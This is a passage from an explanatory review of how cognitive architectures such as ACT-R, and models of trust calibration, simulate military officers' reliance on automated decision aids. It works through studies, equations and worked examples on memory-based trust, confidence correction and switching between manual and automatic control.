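The air-defence description was originally written for people, who can fill in small gaps. Because a computer cannot do this, every goal has to be broken down to the level of keystrokes. Zachary and colleagues estimate that this may double the work of the analysis.

The simulated officer also needs a simulated display to look at. Kieras and Santoro modelled naval air-defence operators with GOMS, a technique that lists a user's goals, the basic operations a system allows, the methods for reaching each goal and the rules for choosing among methods. Their scenario had 70 aircraft and ships and about 650 events over an hour and a half. Programming the display took so much effort that it, rather than modelling the psychology, limited how fast they could work. They even had to rederive some of the navigation formulas that the real equipment used.

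Running the model also exposed a gap in the method. Aircraft sometimes flew out of radar range while the simulated operator was examining them, and the operator got stuck looking for a symbol that had disappeared. Kieras and Santoro added rules that could interrupt any step. The same rules let the simulated operator notice a new aircraft or a spoken message during another task, as real operators must do constantly.

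### A simulated commander

In 1998, the National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* reported no known ACT-R model that worked with a system the modelers had not built themselves. Six years later, Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez, in *Situation Awareness of Commanders*, connected an ACT-R model to OTB, a battle simulation that commanders and their staffs had used for training. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and projecting what will happen next.

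The simulated commander had chunks for the mission, the terrain, and the strength and position of each side's forces. Other chunks held doctrinal templates, which describe how an enemy typically arranges its units. Production rules encoded principles of war covering attack, defence, troops and terrain. The model monitored the battle by working through METT-T, a US Army checklist of mission, enemy, troops, terrain and weather, and time available.

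No commander reads every report from a battlefield, so Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez gave their modelled commander a staff of software agents. Three intelligence agents, stationed at different points, reported the enemy units they could see. Another agent answered questions about the terrain, and another reported on friendly forces and passed orders to them.

In the example, the commander's mission was to destroy every enemy unit without letting any withdraw. The model combined the agents' reports into a sketch of the battlefield and matched it to the best-fitting doctrinal template. It used the template to add enemy units that no agent had reported, and predicted the enemy's plan. After comparing possible courses of action, it chose one and assigned tasks to its units. It waited a few minutes before checking the battlefield again, and made a new plan if, for instance, the enemy seemed to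 be following a different template.

Adding unseen units is realistic, since officers learn doctrine partly to anticipate what they cannot see. It can also convince a commander that units exist when they do not. But much of this reasoning took place outside ACT-R's usual mechanisms. The agents condensed the information, and belief networks then identified the threats by calculating how probable each explanation was given the evidence. If the model misjudged a threat, the mistake might be poor evidence about human memory or attention.

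Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez tested the model with a technique developed for people. They stopped the simulation and asked eight questions about the situation, such as where the enemy was, which template it was using and which units had been destroyed. In one test, each intelligence agent had an omission setting of 0.35, which governed how likely it was to leave something out of a report, and smaller settings for other errors. The model scored 7 out of 8. In another test, with the omission setting at 0.8 and the other error settings also higher, it scored 5.8.

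The modest overall drop may reflect a larger one on the questions about the enemy, because four of the eight questions concerned the commander's own forces, and a different agent supplied that information. If the model answered those four correctly both times, its score on the enemy questions fell from 3 out of 4 to 1.8. The cause is uncertain because the researchers also moved the agents between the two tests, which may have given them a worse view.

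The tests had no questions about what would happen next, so they left out projection, the third part of situation awareness. No human commander took the tests. Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez planned studies with people. Without such data, the scores show that the program can keep track of a battle, but not that it does so as an officer would.

Later military work with ACT-R mostly dealt with narrower jobs. In *Developing a Cognitive Model of Expert Performance for Ship Navigation Maneuvers*, Wong, Kirschenbaum and Peters connected a model of an expert ship handler to a Navy visual simulation to tutor students. *ACT-R in the military* (Loykens, 2025), a bachelor's thesis reviewing the field, covers such tutors, the management of several robots, and a tool to help analysts judge the value of information. In *Applying the SOAR Architecture to Model Cognitive Functions in a Kill Chain*, Zhao (2016)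 proposed a Soar model of Navy decision makers because the Naval Simulation System still did not represent their thinking.

### Adding an AI decision aid

The 2004 model had no AI decision aid, but its intelligence agents did part of an aid's job by reporting to a commander, and their reports were sometimes wrong. A modeller could replace one of these agents with a simulated aid that labels units as hostile or harmless.

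The modeller first has to put the aid's label on a screen, because an officer has to notice a symbol and read it, whereas the agents sent their reports as data messages. The modeller must specify where the label appears, how long it stays there and whether the evidence is beside it or on another page. The simulated officer can then miss a warning because they are attending to something else on the screen.

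The aid also needs a track record, which the model could store as one chunk per report. Juarez-Espinosa and Gonzalez intended to use instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar past cases. In their two tests, though, all three agents had identical error settings, so the commander could not have learned to believe one more than another. The modeller must specify when, if ever, the officer learns whether a report was right.

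Sometimes officers form their own view before consulting the aid. The submarine officers in Project Nemo had algorithms that estimated the enemy's range, course and speed, but the estimates could be absurd or, worse, slightly wrong. Gray and colleagues describe comparing these estimates with one's own as a large part of the officer's art. A model of such an officer needs rules for making an independent estimate so that it can compare that estimate with the aid's.

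Finally, the aid adds actions that the model needs rules for. The officer can accept or reject the aid's answer, look at the evidence, or ask a colleague. Doing nothing may also count as a decision. Zachary and colleagues describe a Navy practice called command by negation, in which a subordinate announces an intention and the superior approves it by saying nothing. If an aid displayed its planned actions under the same rule, an officer too busy to answer would have approved them.

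### Can a model contain what officers trust?

*What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026, *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*) questions whether current cognitive models can support experts' adoption of AI. It argues that defence organisations often approach adoption in rationalistic terms, roughly as a choice between tools on their merits, and that researchers would understand adoption better by studying the workplaces where people use AI. Naturalistic decision making, a tradition that studies experts doing their own jobs, takes this view. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly.

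ACT-R avoids part of this criticism, because a simulated officer who forgets things and sometimes picks the worse rule is not perfectly rational. But officers may trust an aid because a respected colleague vouched for it, or distrust it because an earlier product from the same company let them down. A model that records only this aid's successes and failures will mispredict those officers, however realistically it simulates forgetting.

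Some decisions don't produce clear successes and failures. In triage of critical casualties, for instance, experts disagree and there is often no single right answer. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) links trust in such cases to how closely the AI's way of deciding matches the person's. Choosing between two defensible courses of action may be similar, and a modeller who stored each recommendation as right or wrong would be making up those labels.

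Modellers can reply that interviews and observation will reveal these influences, which they can then add to the model. A colleague's recommendation, for example, can be represented as a chunk like any other. Zachary and colleagues set out to combine naturalistic research with formal modelling. Naturalistic decision making, the critics' own tradition, has helped to develop the tools for this, and Militello (2026) looks back on more than 30 years of its work on cognitive task analysis. Robert Hoffman, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, describes trusting as the product of several interacting processes and calls this account "a reasonable starting point for computational modeling".

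This reply works well when the missing influence is something one officer knows, but less well when the influence depends on how people work together. Kieras and Santoro modelled a four-person team with four models that talked over a simulated intercom, and gave them the rules that experts had stated for reporting new aircraft and questioning suspicious ones. Real Navy teams did these things much later than the models, and the predicted times were off by 33% to 46%, although several other timings were within about 10%. The researchers could not tell whether the experts, the teams or the experiment caused the mismatch. Navy teams also organise themselves, so there was no standard procedure to copy.

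Kieras and Santoro suggest having experts watch a model work and criticise what it does. That would catch many mistakes, but probably not this one, because the model was already doing what the experts said it should.

*Macrocognition in Submarine Command and Control*, a 2018 study of a simulated control room, found that team communication patterns differed between three kinds of operation, so a model based on one may not fit another. Yet *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) observes that current models of people working with automation tend to pair one person with one machine.

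Rank is easy to confuse with experience. Kirschenbaum and Gray compared junior officers, department heads and commanders, but each officer decided alone. Their data can help a modeller represent a junior officer's more limited knowledge, but not predict whether that officer would reject an aid's advice after the commander had accepted it.

Responsibility raises a similar problem. Kirschenbaum and Gray note that the officer in charge is ultimately responsible for the outcome of an encounter, but no ship or career is at risk in a simulation. A modeller could represent responsibility as a larger penalty for error, which might make the simulated officer check more. A real officer might instead follow the aid because that would be easier to defend at an inquiry. The modeller would need to know how responsibility affects real officers before setting the penalty.

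Some of the rules will also change. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making US Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. A modeller can add a new permission in an afternoon, but has to observe officers again to find out how they behave once they have it.

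## Trust learned from remembered cases

A simulated officer who can read an aid's label, and has rules for accepting or rejecting it, still needs a way to judge how good the aid is. In 2020, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues argued in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* that ACT-R already provides one. Their model of people using an aid stores what happened on earlier occasions, and its trust is the expectation those memories produce, with no special mechanism for trust. If this account is right, a modeller can predict an officer's trust from a record of the officer's dealings with the aid, without a questionnaire or a personality test.

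The model uses instance-based learning, a theory that Lebiere and two other researchers proposed in 2003. In this theory, people use similar past cases to estimate how each option will turn out, then take the one that looks best. Each remembered case is an instance, a chunk that holds the cues that were present, the choice the person made and the outcome. For someone searching drone imagery for a target, the cues in one instance might be that two sensors had detected the target and the data were 15 hours old. The person's choice might be the aid, and the outcome might be that the aid was right and the search took 3 seconds.

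In 2004, Lee and See published a conceptual model of how trust changes with use. In their model, trust shapes a person's intention to use a machine, the intention leads to use, and the machine's performance then affects trust. Blaha and colleagues turned this loop into equations that give a number for trust after any sequence of successes and failures.

### From memories to an expectation

The calculation starts with the activation of each memory:

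*A* = ln(*t*₁⁻ᵈ + *t*₂⁻ᵈ + …) + noise

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times since each occasion the person met this case, and *d* is the decay rate. With ACT-R's default decay of 0.5, and times in seconds, each occasion contributes 1 divided by the square root of its age, which is 0.5 after 4 seconds and 0.1 after 100. Repeated cases are easier to recall because they have more terms in the sum. The noise is a random amount, with a default scale of 0.25, that changes at every recall, so a simulated officer may choose the aid on one occasion and decline it on another even when nothing relevant has changed.

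A memory also has to fit the present situation, so the model calculates a match score:

*M* = *A* + *MP* × (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + …)

Each *S* compares one cue on the screen with the same cue in the remembered case. It is 0 if the two are identical and falls linearly to −1 when they differ as much as possible. *MP*, the mismatch penalty, is 1 by default. If the screen shows one sensor and the number can range from one to three, a remembered case with two sensors loses 0.5 and a case with three loses 1.

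The match scores then become weights that add up to 1:

*P* = e^(*M*/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(*M*/τ) over all the memories)

The temperature, τ, controls how much the best-matching memories dominate the rest. Blaha and colleagues do not list a temperature among their settings. *Credit Assignment* (2023), which uses the same kind of model, gives the usual value as the noise setting times the square root of 2, which is 0.354 here. PyIBL's *Internals*, the manual for a software library that runs instance-based models, gives the same default but notes that modellers often set the temperature to 1.

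Finally, the model blends the remembered outcomes, *v*, into one expectation:

*V* = *P*₁ × *v*₁ + *P*₂ × *v*₂ + …

Blaha and colleagues use a more general form of this step, which finds the value that differs least from the remembered outcomes, giving more weight to those with a higher *P*. When the outcomes are numbers, this value is the weighted average above. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, *V* is how reliable the person expects the aid to be.

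Suppose, to illustrate the equations, that an aid was right 100 seconds ago, right again 10 seconds ago and wrong 5 seconds ago. This invented example leaves out noise and differences in cues, and it assumes that the two successes were identical, so ACT-R stores them as one memory.

| Memory | Seconds since each occasion | Sum inside the logarithm | Activation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 10 and 100 | 0.316 + 0.100 = 0.416 | −0.88 | 45% |
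| The aid was wrong | 5 | 0.447 | −0.80 | 55% |

The officer expects the aid to be right about 45% of the time, although it was right two times out of three, because the single failure is so recent that it outweighs both successes. If the officer does nothing for a minute, the expectation rises to about 79% without new evidence, because by then the failure is hardly more recent than the last success. After a very long wait it would approach 88%, well above the aid's record, because a low temperature exaggerates differences between memories. With the temperature at 1, the three figures would be 48%, 62% and 67%.

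Expected reliability also depends on how the model stores cases. If the two successes had differed in some detail, such as the age of the data, ACT-R would have stored them as separate memories, and the expected reliability 5 seconds after the failure would have been only 28%. A modeller who adds another cue to each instance may therefore unintentionally change how sharply the simulated officer reacts to a failure.

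### Searching drone imagery

Blaha and colleagues compared the model with 16 people doing a task called COBALT. The paper describes them only as participants, so the results should not be read as evidence about serving officers. Each person searched for a red circle in an overhead image that was too large to see all at once, using arrow buttons to pan across it. Before the image opened, they had to choose one of two sources of help.

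The automated aid displayed an arrow immediately. The arrow pointed to the target on 70% of the searches and to a random place on the rest. The other source, labelled "commander", was always right, but its arrow appeared 5 seconds later. People who chose the commander could wait for the arrow or start searching by themselves. If people followed a wrong arrow from the aid, it disappeared when they reached the false location, and they could then ask for the commander's arrow.

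The screen also gave clues about whether the aid would work. The aid failed whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or only one sensor had detected the target. One display showed only the age of the data, and another showed only the number of sensors. Two others showed both, one in a sentence and the other in a graphic with a circle for each sensor and brighter circles for newer data. A person who knew the rule could predict every failure from the displays that showed both clues, but only some failures from those that showed one.

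Each participant used the displays in random order, doing 143 searches with each and 572 in all. After each display, they rated the aid's reliability from 0 to 100%. The data come from an earlier project by the same group. Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019) used the task in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* to study whether extra information on the screen adds to workload, but presented only one participant's data.

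The simulated person begins with three instances, which Blaha and colleagues say people could have picked up from the instructions or a few practice searches.

| Cues | Choice | Result | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, data 1 hour old | Aid | Right | 3 seconds |
| One sensor, data 36 hours old | Aid | Wrong | 15 seconds |
| Two sensors, data of medium age | Commander | Right | 8 seconds |

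Because of these instances, the model treats old data and a single sensor as bad signs from the start. On each search, it blends its memories to estimate how long the search would take with each source of help and chooses the quicker one. It then estimates whether the aid's arrow will be right, and follows the arrow if so.

The model picks the option with the shorter expected time, so it can pick an aid even when the aid's estimated reliability is not very high. With the starting times in the table, choosing the aid saves time on average if it has more than about a 58% chance of being right. Always choosing the aid, regardless of the clues, would take an average of 6.6 seconds per search, compared with 8 seconds for always asking the commander. A modeller therefore can't infer much about an officer's trust from their willingness to use an aid without also knowing how long the alternative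 takes.

### How well the model matched people

Blaha and colleagues measured reliance by its positive and negative predictive power. Positive predictive power is how often the aid was right when the person chose it. Negative predictive power is how often the aid would have been wrong when the person chose the commander. Someone choosing at random would score about 0.70 on the first measure and 0.30 on the second, because the aid was right on 70% of searches.

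In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) reran the model with 20 simulated people for each display and reported the figures below. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Display | Aid chosen | Positive predictive power | Negative predictive power | Failures avoided, out of 30 in 100 searches | Needless requests to the commander in 100 searches |
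|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 72% | 0.77 | 0.47 | 13 | 15 |
| Number only | 67% | 0.79 | 0.49 | 16 | 17 |
| Both (sentence or graphic) | 82% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 15 | 3 |

One sentence in the 2021 paper gives a negative predictive power of 0.48 for the age and "text" displays. "Text" must be a slip for "number", because the same sentence gives 0.81 for text and a later passage gives the two figures in the table.

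Despite the score of 0.81, the model avoided only about half of the failures, even when both clues were on the screen and every failure was predictable. It avoided about as many with a single clue. The second clue mainly stopped it from asking the commander in cases where the aid would have been right.

The model falls short because it averages over similar cases and never forms a rule, so nothing in it represents the 24-hour limit. When the screen shows data 25 hours old, a remembered success with data 23 hours old keeps about 85% of the weight it would have if the ages were equal. A remembered success with two sensors keeps about a quarter of its weight when the screen shows only one sensor. Remembered successes therefore make the aid look better than it is in situations where it is certain to fail.

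People scored about as well as the model on positive predictive power with every display, and on negative predictive power when they had both clues. Like the model, they failed to use all the information on the screen. But with only one clue, people scored much higher than the model on negative predictive power. Their negative predictive power was generally about as high as their positive predictive power, and it was highest when they saw only the number of sensors.

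Blaha and colleagues suggest that people carried over what they had learned from other displays, whereas their simulated people started afresh each time. Lebiere and colleagues later found some support for this: the model's negative predictive power with one clue rose when they let it keep its memories from a display with two clues. People may instead have learned a rule. Anyone who noticed that the aid always failed with one sensor, and asked the commander only then, would have had a perfect negative predictive power on the number display. The order of the displays could help decide between these explanations, because people who started with the number display had nothing to carry over. However, with 16 people and four displays, only about four would have started with each.

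Negative predictive power was much lower in the second step, when people who had chosen the aid decided whether to follow its arrow. When they went against the arrow, it was wrong only about a quarter of the time, so they would usually have done better to follow it. The model's figures were similar, at 0.28 to 0.30, but they deserve little weight. With the age display, the aid was right on 77% of the searches for which the model chose it, but the reported averages imply that it was right 60% of the time when the model followed the arrow and 72% when it did not. In a single run, the overall rate must lie between the other two, so the rates must have differed greatly between runs.

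The ratings of the aid's reliability relate most directly to trust. Lebiere and colleagues obtained the model's rating by blending its memories without specifying any cues, which is like asking a person how reliable the aid is in general.

| Display | People's average rating | Model's average rating | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Number only | 74% | 80% | 70% |
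| Both, in a sentence | 82% | 80% | 70% |
| Both, in a graphic | 80% | 81% | 70% |

Blaha and colleagues had not adjusted any of ACT-R's settings to fit these ratings, so the model's closeness to them is impressive, as is the fact that it erred in the same direction as people. The model was less impressive at predicting how the ratings differed between displays. Its average error was 2.75 percentage points, compared with 3.25 for a constant guess of 78%. Except with the number display, people also differed from one another about twice as much as the simulated people did, which is expected when every simulated person has the same settings and starting memories.

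Both the people and the model probably overrated the aid because they mostly saw it at its best. They chose it more often when the clues were good, and did not find out what it would have done on the other searches. Lebiere and colleagues point out that the model's ratings are close to its positive predictive power, and conclude that its judgement is well calibrated. That is a fair description of how well the aid performs when the officer decides to use it, but 80% would be too high an estimate of how well it would perform unattended.

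These results make a good case that memory can produce realistic trust in one controlled task, though the case is weaker because Blaha and colleagues used the same 16 people's data to develop the model. Later researchers seem to have applied the theory more widely than they have tested it as an account of trust. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) covers an instance-based model of trust among dispatchers of fully automated metro trains but notes that the model lacked validation. In *Cognitive AI*, Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues describe work at Carnegie Mellon University to give AI systems instance-based models of the people they advise, so that the systems can adjust their advice.

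### Does trust need a mechanism of its own?

Blaha and colleagues did not compare their model with one that represents trust separately. Another group of ACT-R modellers made that comparison in games played for points and found that memory alone was not enough.

In *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016) had 320 online workers play two 50-round games in which each player either cooperates or tries to profit at the other's expense. The other player was a simple program, though the workers believed it was a person. The model learned from past rounds and from rewards, and kept two running scores. The first, for trust, rose when the other player cooperated and fell when it did not. The second, for the need to rebuild trust, rose when neither player cooperated. The two scores determined whether the model was rewarded for increasing both players'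 points, only the other player's, or its own at the other's expense.

The group published the model's predictions in advance. Across 16 versions of the experiment, the predictions correlated 0.66 with what people did, compared with 0.50 for the best of five versions of the model without trust scores. This is only indirect evidence about decision aids, because the scores help determine when the model is generous to a partner who may reciprocate, and a radar aid does not become more accurate when an officer gives it another chance.

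Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, came closer to the situation of an officer using an AI aid by telling half of the participants that their partners were computer programs. In each of 120 rounds, participants divided 40 points between themselves and three partners. One partner was always available, another about every third round and the last about every sixth. An available partner received four times what the participant had sent and, for the first 70 rounds, returned three-quarters of that amount. Participants came to send most of their points to the partner who was always available, although all three were equally generous.

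After round 70, all three partners returned only a quarter, so participants no longer gained by sending points. Within about three rounds, they sent less to their usual partner and more to the other two, whom they had barely seen in action since the change. Collins and Juvina interpret this as an attempt to build trust where it was needed. Before the change, their model fitted people's behaviour equally well with or without the trust scores, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.83 for the full model and 0.41 for the version with neither score. Whether participants thought their partners were people or programs made little difference.

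Collins and Juvina recruited only 44 people and excluded 11 for erratic play, and they fitted the model to the data, which favours the version with more adjustable parameters. A person with no special mechanism for trust might also try other partners when the usual one gets worse, simply by comparing what each is likely to return. Still, the pattern suggests that the memory account is most likely to fail when an aid changes. In COBALT the aid was right 70% of the time throughout, so the experiment resembled the first 70 rounds of the game, when the simpler model did just as well. Officers' aids do change, as when the Pentagon moved Maven to other language models. An officer who tries an aid again after an update, despite bad memories of the old version, is relying on more than memories of how it performed.

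Juvina, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Theory of Learned Trust in Interpersonal and Human-Machine Interactions*, use a model of this kind to explain why a breach of trust does more damage early in a relationship than later. Memory could produce this effect even though recent events count most in the memory account, because an officer who sees an aid fail early may stop using it and never see the successes that would have outweighed the failure.

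### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

In COBALT, the clues on the screen were accurate. Many real aids give a confidence score instead, which can be misleading. Neural networks, including language models, tend to be overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this.

Two hundred online participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half of the time in each of four groups. Its confidence roughly matched its accuracy in the first group, was too high in the second and was too low in the third. In the fourth,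 the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence within 50 trials and ended up as accurate as those with the standard AI. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

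Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model that stores no cases. It describes each person by a baseline trust, *b*, and a sensitivity to the AI's confidence, *w*. If the AI reports confidence *c*, the person's estimate *v* of the chance that it is right follows from:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

After each trial, the person compares *v* with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and moves *b* and *w* by a fraction of the difference. When the AI reports 50% confidence, the last term is zero and *b* alone determines the estimate. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9. When the AI reported 50% confidence, these people at first expected it to be right about 65% of the time, and by the end about 13%.

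The size of the fraction depended on whether the AI had been right or wrong. People changed their baseline trust more after errors when the AI was overconfident, and more after correct answers when it was underconfident. The model agreed with people's judgements on 75% of trials. It describes those who never learned the reversed scores as having changed *w* very slowly, but does not explain why.

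An instance-based model could treat the confidence score as another cue, like the age of the data in COBALT. It would probably learn too easily that the scores were reversed, because a few starting memories in which high confidence meant a right answer would soon fade. To reproduce the behaviour of the people who never learned this, a modeller would have to give the assumption that confidence means accuracy much more weight than COBALT's three starting instances had.

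Measuring trust before and after a pause would help distinguish these models. Suppose an officer sees a mostly reliable aid fail, then spends ten minutes on another task. In the instance-based model, trust recovers during the break, as in the illustration above, because the failure is no longer recent. In Li and Steyvers's model, trust stays the same until the officer gets more feedback. Juvina and colleagues predict that trust decays when there is no evidence either way. The experiment would be easy to run, and officers are interrupted often enough for the result to matter.

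An AI aid's overconfidence may be less dangerous than it seems when people use the same aid often and quickly learn whether it was right. Li and Steyvers note that late or missing feedback would probably make this learning harder, and that their participants could not check the AI's answers themselves. An officer who has learned to discount one model's confidence may also keep doing so with a better-calibrated replacement, and so trust it too little.

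### What the memories leave out

Lee and See's conceptual model includes influences from the individual, the organisation, the culture and the surroundings. Blaha and colleagues left these out, and their model still came close to people's ratings. But the experiment held many of these influences constant, as Blaha and colleagues point out, so it could not have shown their importance or established that experience matters most. They leave open whether the model would work in less controlled settings.

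A modeller can store a colleague's warning about the aid as one more memory, but the simulated officer would in effect forget it as soon as the aid worked once. With the default settings and time measured in seconds, a warning from yesterday would have less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight of a success 10 seconds ago. Real officers probably do not forget warnings this quickly, especially if they respect the colleague. The modeller would have to assume that the officer keeps recalling the warning, or represent it as a rule, and nothing in the experiment shows how to do either.

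Instructions raise a similar difficulty. The three starting instances stand in for what people learned from the instructions and practice, but each instance can represent only one case. A rule such as "The aid fails when data are more than 24 hours old" covers every case with data that old, and an officer who has read it can act on it before seeing the aid fail. The same applies to an order to use the aid or an account of how its developers tested it.

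The model would behave in exactly the same way if COBALT's commander button were labelled "slow but accurate", since it learns only that this source is right and takes longer. An officer who interrupts a real commander for help with every third search may lose reputation as well as time, and so rely on the aid more than the model predicts. Another officer may ask the commander more often than necessary, so that the commander shares the blame if something goes wrong.

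## Reliance when decisions take seconds

The simulated people in COBALT consulted their memories before each search, when nothing on the screen was moving. An operator steering a remote vehicle has less time. If the autopilot starts to drift, the operator has to notice and take over before the vehicle leaves the road, and recalling earlier drives may take too long.

ACT-R puts a number on the delay. A production rule always takes about 50 milliseconds, but Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, explain that the time to retrieve a memory depends on its activation, *A*:

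retrieval time = *F* × e^(−*A*)

The modeller sets the scaling factor, *F*. If *F* is 1 second and we ignore noise, a person takes 2.2 seconds to recall a case they met once, 5 seconds ago, and 10 seconds to recall one they met once, 100 seconds ago. Repetition speeds up recall, so a case that came up 25 times about 100 seconds ago takes only 0.4 seconds.

Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, conclude from this delay that instance-based learning does not suit time-critical decisions. That conclusion may be too strong, because a modeller can choose a smaller *F* to shorten the delay. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, also note that rules can keep firing during a memory request, so slow recall need not stop the operator from steering. It would still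 delay the decision to take over, which could then come too late on a winding road. Operators could avoid the delay by keeping a running judgement of the automation ready to use.

### Trust against self-confidence

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe such a judgement. They built on decision field theory, in which a preference grows over time until it crosses a threshold and the person acts. In their extended version, operators hold one belief about how capable the automation is and another about how well they could do the job by hand. Three equations turn these beliefs into a preference:

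new *B* = *B* + (*C* − *B*) ÷ *b*

new *T* = (1 − *s*) × *T* + *s* × *B* + noise

*P* = *T* − *SC*

The belief, *B*, moves towards the automation's true capability, *C*, reaching it in one step if the display reveals that capability perfectly (*b* = 1) and more slowly if the display is less clear. Trust, *T*, then follows the belief at a speed set by *s*. Self-confidence, *SC*, follows the operator's own capability in the same way. The operator switches to automatic control when the preference, *P*, rises above a threshold, θ, and to manual control when it falls below −θ. Between the two, the operator stays in the current mode. Trust in these equations is a delayed and noisy copy of a belief, although Gao and Lee call it an emotional response.

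Suppose that trust is 0.9, self-confidence is 0.7, *s* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.27. The automation then develops a fault that cuts its capability from 0.9 to 0.3, and a perfect display shows this at once. Without noise, trust falls to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.375 over the next three steps. The operator takes over only on the third step, when the preference reaches −0.325. If the fault clears, trust climbs back towards 0.9, but the preference can't rise above 0.2 without noise. The operator stays on manual until a random fluctuation carries the preference over the threshold, even though the automation is again better than manual control.

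Recovery also depends on whether operators can watch the automation while not using it. A controller who ignores a radar's output can still see how well the radar is working, but someone has to use a photocopier's sorter to learn whether it sorts pages properly. When operators cannot see the automation's performance, the model moves their belief about its capability towards the starting value instead of the true one. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators returned to repaired automation sooner if they could observe it throughout. An AI aid that kept displaying its suggestions while an officer worked by hand might therefore regain the officer's trust faster.

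To test the theory, Gao and Lee used data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant over three days, in four-minute trials. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls. Half of the participants heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people used the automation. Most people spent a whole trial in one mode, and the model could not reproduce this without its threshold. In one condition, removing the threshold cut the fit from 79% to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching modes. Gao and Lee tuned some of the model's settings to fit the same data, so these percentages overstate how well the model predicts people's behaviour.

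The theory does not represent juice, heaters or pumps. The modeller must supply the true capability of both the automation and the operator at every step, and the model returns only a choice of mode. A model would have to perform the task itself to predict how much juice an operator would burn, or how a slower keyboard would affect manual control and therefore trust.

### Learning from reward

ACT-R can keep a running judgement of its own in the utilities of its production rules. When several rules match the situation, the probability of choosing rule *i* is:

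*P*ᵢ = e^(*U*ᵢ/(√2 × *s*)) ÷ (the sum of e^(*U*/(√2 × *s*)) over all the matching rules)

Here *s* is the amount of noise, not the *s* in Gao and Lee's equations. If two rules have utilities of 6 and 5 and *s* is 0.5, ACT-R picks the first about 80% of the time. With no noise, it always picks the rule with the higher utility.

Each reward then adjusts the utility of every rule that has fired since the last one:

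new *U* = *U* + α × (*R* − *U*)

The learning rate, α, is 0.2 by default. *R* is the reward minus the seconds between choosing the rule and receiving the reward, so a rule gains more if success follows quickly. Suppose a rule with a utility of 5 leads to a reward of 10 after half a second. *R* is 9.5, and the utility rises to 5.9. If the rule instead fails and the reward is zero after the same delay, *R* is −0.5, and the utility falls to 3.9. The model does not need to recall the event later, because the utility already includes its effect.

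Because time in seconds is subtracted from the reward, the size of the reward can determine whether a simulated officer checks an aid's advice. Suppose accepting the advice takes half a second and is right 80% of the time, while checking first takes 1.5 seconds and is right 95% of the time. If a right answer earns 10, accepting earns 7.5 on average and checking earns 8, so the officer learns to check. If a right answer earns 5, the averages are 3.5 and 3.25, so the officer learns to accept. The aid is the same in both cases, but in the second the modeller has assumed that the officer cares less about being right.

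*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, Naval Research Laboratory, 2014) uses utility learning to model how 60 students responded to an imperfect alarm. The students earned 3 points for each second they kept a mouse pointer on a moving box, and could earn another 100 by switching to a hidden window when a cart there was ready. The alarm was a tone that was meant to signal when the cart was ready. The study compared four versions, ranging from one that caught 67% of ready carts and rarely gave false alarms to one that caught 91% but gave more false alarms.

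The students responded to about 97% of the tones, whichever version they had. The model reproduced their switches after a tone almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98) and their other switches fairly well (0.79), without storing any memories of the alarm. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because when people answer nearly every alarm, the number of alarms largely fixes the number of switches, and the model had only four averages to match. False alarms also had little effect on a student's score, since looking away for two seconds lost 6 points. Zuniga and colleagues suggest that this is why the students didn't adjust to the alarm's errors. People might adjust quickly if false alarms had worse consequences, for example if a sailor had to wake the captain for every alert.

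### Following a line

Morita and colleagues combined ACT-R's utility learning with Gao and Lee's comparison of trust and self-confidence. They modelled an experiment that Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues reported in *Experimental Investigation of Calibration and Resolution in Human-Automation System Interaction* (2013). Participants had to keep a red circle, the "vehicle", on a winding black line that scrolled down the screen and could change direction every two seconds. They steered with the left and right arrow keys or let an automatic mode steer, and could switch between the two at any time with the space bar.

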